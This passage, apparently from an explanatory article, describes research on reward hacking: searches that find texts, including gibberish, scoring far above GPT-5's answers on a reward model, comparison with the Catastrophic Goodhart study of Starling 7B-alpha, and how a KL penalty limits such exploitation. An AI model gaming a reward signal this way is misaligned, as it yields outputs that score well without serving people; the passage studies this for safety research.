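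The evidence that search strength matters is better. In version B, the texts scored −18.2 on average before the search began, and about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers. By the end, they scored 43.8 on average, and all of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers. The reward model, the kind of text and the length limit stayed the same, so the search must account for the change.

Random sampling would not have found these texts. For each prompt, the team scored eight random texts, whose scores ranged on average from −4.16 to −2.33. If such scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.64, which puts version A's average of 33.6 more than 50 standard deviations above the random texts. A researcher could score random text for years, see nothing unusual and wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe to optimize.

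An earlier study shows that a directed search of a huge option set can also find very little. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for extreme scores from an older reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, then ran a 1,000-step search for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. The number of possible strings of that length has hundreds of digits, but the best one they found scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers from a Llama chat model. Starling may have no extreme scores at that length, or a stronger search might have found them. Comparing the two studies can't settle this because they used different reward models, lengths and methods.

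A large option set is therefore not enough to produce a strange winner. It isn't necessary either, since "Sports bra" came first among 7,530 items, far fewer than in the vocabulary where "love" came first. But more options do leave more room for errors that a strong search can find, and soon make it impossible to rule those errors out by checking. A direct test would be to ask people to predict the winners, then run the same search on one reward model with limits of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens.

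Ordinary training may never produce the gibberish, even where it scores highest, because it usually penalizes a model for drifting away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. Kwa and colleagues calculated what would happen with the penalty on if a chatbot used their highest-scoring string in just 1% of its answers. Its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures the drift, would be about 13, more than the 10 for picking the best of 60,000 samples, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Gibberish with a much larger score advantage would more easily outweigh the penalty. The penalty gives much less protection against text that the starting model already writes fairly often, such as a story that ends with a wedding party.
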